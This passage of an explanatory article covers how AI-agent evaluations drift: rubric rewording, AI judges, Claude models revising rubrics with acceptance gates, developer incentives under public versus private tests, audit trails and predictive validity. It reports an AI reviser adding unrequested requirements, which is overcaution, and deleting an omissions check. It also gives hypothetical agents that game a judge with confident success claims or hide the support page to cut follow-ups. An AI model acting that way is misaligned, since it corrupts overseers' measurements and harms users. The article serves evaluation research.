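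| Score on these runs | 43% with the old wording, 50% with the new |
| Same judge rerun with the old wording | 5 failures became passes, and 4 passes became failures |
| Blind human check | Experts read 24 of the new passes, all 6 new failures and 20 runs with unchanged verdicts |
| Experts agreed with | 18 of the 24 new passes, 2 of the 6 new failures and 18 of the 20 unchanged verdicts |
| Decision | Reword and regrade |

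*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares rubric versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the verdicts that changed. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split of 48 to 6 would occur less than once in a million tries. Such a split shows that the new wording raises the score, but not that the increase is justified.

If the human-checked sample is typical, about 36 of the 48 new passes are right and 12 are wrong. When the new failures are included, the edit fixes about 38 wrong verdicts and makes 16 correct ones wrong. The grader therefore makes 22 fewer errors, and the edit counts as a correction. But the sample is small, and the true share of new passes that are right could plausibly be as low as 55%, in which case the edit would barely help.

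The team sends the edit back anyway, because in all six bad passes in the sample, a signed-in customer got a refund on someone else's order. Requiring the order to belong to the customer's account should remove most of the bad passes and keep the correct ones.

The experts didn't see dates, versions or verdicts, and the 20 unchanged runs kept them from assuming that every run was in dispute. Those 20 also revealed two errors that occur under both wordings. Reading 50 runs carefully might take an expert a day, so a team that edits its rubric every week will want to check several edits at once. It should still regrade the runs with each edit separately, to learn which edit caused which flips.

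### When an AI model revises the rubric

Asking an AI model to review the rubric is much cheaper. Asgari and colleagues tested this approach on 108 reports about security weaknesses in 12 invented cloud systems. They had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. An AI model revised the rubrics over four rounds, looking for ambiguities and gaps, while the same judge graded the same reports throughout.

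A hand-written rubric initially passed 97% of the correct reports. After Claude Opus revised it over four rounds, it passed 6% in one run and 11% in another. The model had added requirements the task never mentioned, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses. A different rubric, which the researchers had improved using human-style pass-or-fail labels, became too lenient. The model deleted a general question about whether the report had missed any other real weakness, calling it vague, and the share of unexpected omissions the grader caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

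Overall accuracy can hide such damage, as it did with the judges of programming comments. One rubric that failed nearly every report would be right 89% of the time on a set where 90% of reports were flawed, so the researchers give separate figures for correct and flawed work.

They also tested four rules, called gates, for deciding which revisions to accept. Two of the gates give each criterion credit for the flawed reports it catches. If a report fails on two criteria, each gets half the credit. If it fails on only one, that criterion has a unique catch, because deleting the criterion would let the report pass.

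| Gate | What it blocks | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Revisions that make verdicts on labelled reports noticeably worse | Accepted one that cut the share of correct reports passed from 96% to 71% on other systems |
| Provenance freeze | Changes to criteria that came from people or labels, and new criteria that fail more than half of all reports | Let in criteria that wrongly failed a smaller share of reports |
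| Credit gate | Deleting a criterion with a unique catch, or adding one that fails correct reports | Allowed the deletion of the question about omissions, because too few labelled reports tested it |
| Credit gate plus freeze | Everything that either one blocks | Failed in one of ten series of revisions, where the share of correct reports passed fell from 75% to 58% |

The support team's 100 refund runs show why the credit gate needs the freeze. Suppose experts agree that the 60 incomplete runs should fail. Of these, 25 fail only on the explanation, 20 only on identity, and 15 on all three criteria. The explanation criterion gets 25 + 15/3 = 30 credits, identity gets 25, and the correct refund gets 5. Every run with a wrong refund also failed the other two criteria, so the refund criterion has no unique catches. The credit gate would therefore let someone delete it, even though it is the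 most important criterion in the rubric. A freeze on criteria that people wrote would keep it.

All the models that judged, wrote or revised rubrics in this study were Claude models, so other model families may behave differently. Still, a team that lets a model revise a rubric unsupervised can't assume the standard will stay the same.

### How developers respond to a test

A perfect grader can still lead a developer to neglect abilities that the test leaves out. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. There is a finite set of tasks F, and each task f has a weight μ(f) that reflects how much people need it. The evaluator wants a model θ that does well on the weighted average:

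u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

Here f(θ) is the model's performance on the task. The evaluator and the developer may each know about only some of the tasks, and neither knows exactly which ones the other knows. The evaluator moves first, announcing how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds the model it expects to score highest.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed test that doesn't cover every task, the best choice for the developer will differ from the best choice for society under at least one set of needs. This is a worst-case result and doesn't mean that every published test fails.

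The evaluator can do better by drawing a task at random from a private set, because the developer then has to train for everything it thinks might come up. The loss to society is then at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest difference between two models on any task and TV is the share of weight that would have to move for the developer's beliefs about the test to match society's needs. A private test can encourage work on an ability the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer believes it might be tested. If the developer correctly guesses that the test is narrow, secrecy helps much less.

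A score from one random task is very noisy, so the evaluator will want to use several, but the developer learns from each task it sees. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about society's needs and sees k tasks in each of t rounds, the limit on the loss becomes:

4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed per round, the fraction reaches 17% after 10 rounds and 50% after 50 rounds. Revealing one task per round keeps it to 2% after 10 rounds and 11% after 50.

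The paper's main result is that outside feedback can counteract this. In each round, the evaluator uses complaints, incident reports and audits to find a need the test covers poorly, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight towards it. After t rounds, the part of the limit that comes from the test's original bias has shrunk in proportion to (1 − ρ)ᵗ, so at ρ = 0.1 only about 12% remains after 20 rounds. Some error persists because each correction is imprecise.

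The paper also offers a formula for how many tasks to reveal per round, where σ is the standard deviation of task scores:

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

With 400 tasks, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives three or four tasks. A score based on so few would have a standard error of about 27 points, far too noisy for a monthly test. The formula weights score variance and lost performance equally, so a team that needs precise scores would have to give variance more weight.

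Truong and colleagues tested the theory using the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They estimated eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of these skills, so it knew about only the 90 tasks that needed none of the other four. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight.

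When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer concentrated on the four known skills, however many tasks were published. With a random private test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the ideal division. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the test, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, the loss peaked and then fell. No real developers took part, so the experiment illustrates the theory but is weak evidence of how companies behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a related game in which several developers compete at once.

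In the model, a score differs from the agent's true performance only through the luck of which tasks come up. The model doesn't include a judge that an agent could exploit or a rubric that could be loosened. If a real judge accepts any reply that ends with a confident claim of success, an agent that learns this will score higher on every task, including private ones it has never seen. Adding tasks in response to complaints won't help if the same judge grades them.

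The evaluator in the model also has no stake in a high score, whereas the support team both builds the agent and writes the rubric, so it can raise the score by editing the rubric without changing the agent. A fuller model would distinguish the agent's performance from the grader's verdict, and would use outside feedback to correct the grader as well as the choice of tasks.

### Private tests and public audit trails

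Private tests may not help everywhere. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They treat this result as a hypothesis to test, not a forecast. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that a private test can still overstate ability if its tasks closely resemble those used in training.

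In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a private test open to scrutiny by publishing its design while hiding its questions. Their example is the SAT, an American college admissions test whose questions are secret. The College Board publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) also favours publishing procedures without exposing live questions.

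The suggestion is less clear about the grader, because Truong and colleagues list scoring thresholds among the things to hide but later list scoring methods among the things to publish. Outsiders can't tell when someone lowers a hidden threshold. An evaluator that has to hide the threshold could still announce each change and how it affects the scores of stored runs.

Publishing more about the test doesn't prevent developers from choosing which results to show. According to the same paper, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest.

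*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests assume, what the evaluator did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. The evaluator would also publish a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

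OpenAI published its findings on SWE-Bench Pro but not its labels for each task, so outsiders can't rescore the models on the sound tasks alone.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal tests. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one such test, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI didn't say what the test contained or how anyone had checked it, so outsiders can't assess the gain.

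Developers could exploit tasks that an audit trail labels as lenient, so an evaluator may have to withhold those labels until it retires the tasks. An audit trail also doesn't stop a company from auditing only the tests on which it scores below its rivals. If a test uses an AI judge, the trail would need to record the judge's version and each rubric change.

### Judging a test by what it predicts

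A team can follow all these rules and still have a score that reflects little of its customers' experience. Patel and colleagues argue for judging rankings by their predictive validity, or how well agents' order on a test predicts their order elsewhere. They propose checking this on held-out tasks, different kinds of task, and reworded versions of the same tasks. They expect the rank correlation to be below 0.85 on at least two of these checks, and say they will publish their position as refuted if a controlled experiment shows otherwise.

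Their best evidence comes from a contest with 149 teams and a hidden final test. Among 20 teams in the planning section, public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69, and average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden test. Among 13 teams in the execution section, the correlation was −0.13, but with so few teams it could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. In a separate test of maintenance agents, the success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vaguer language of real operators.

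A rank correlation can't detect a looser rubric that raises every agent's score equally, so the support team should also compare its scores with what happens to real customers. Suppose the pass rate rises from 40% to 56%, while the share of real refund requests settled without a second message rises from 61% to 62%. Harder real requests could explain the gap, but the team would have good reason to regrade its old attempts.

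Results from deployed agents take time to collect and can become targets themselves. For example, an agent could reduce follow-up messages from users by making the support page harder to find. Patel and colleagues also have no data yet on whether their rankings predict outcomes such as fewer incidents or operator overrides.

METR's use of maintainers comes closer to the real decision about whether to accept a patch, but it also shows how inconsistent expert reviewers can be. METR gave the maintainers 47 original human patches that the projects had already accepted, without saying who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates would have been 35 points instead of 24.

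Human standards can also change over time. METR warns that maintainers' expectations may change as AI writes more code, and Asgari and colleagues cite research in which people changed their criteria as they graded. Teams can check for this by mixing old attempts into each new batch without telling the experts. If the experts passed 45 of 100 attempts in March and pass 52 of the same attempts in June, a 7-point rise in the human-graded score could come entirely from looser grading.
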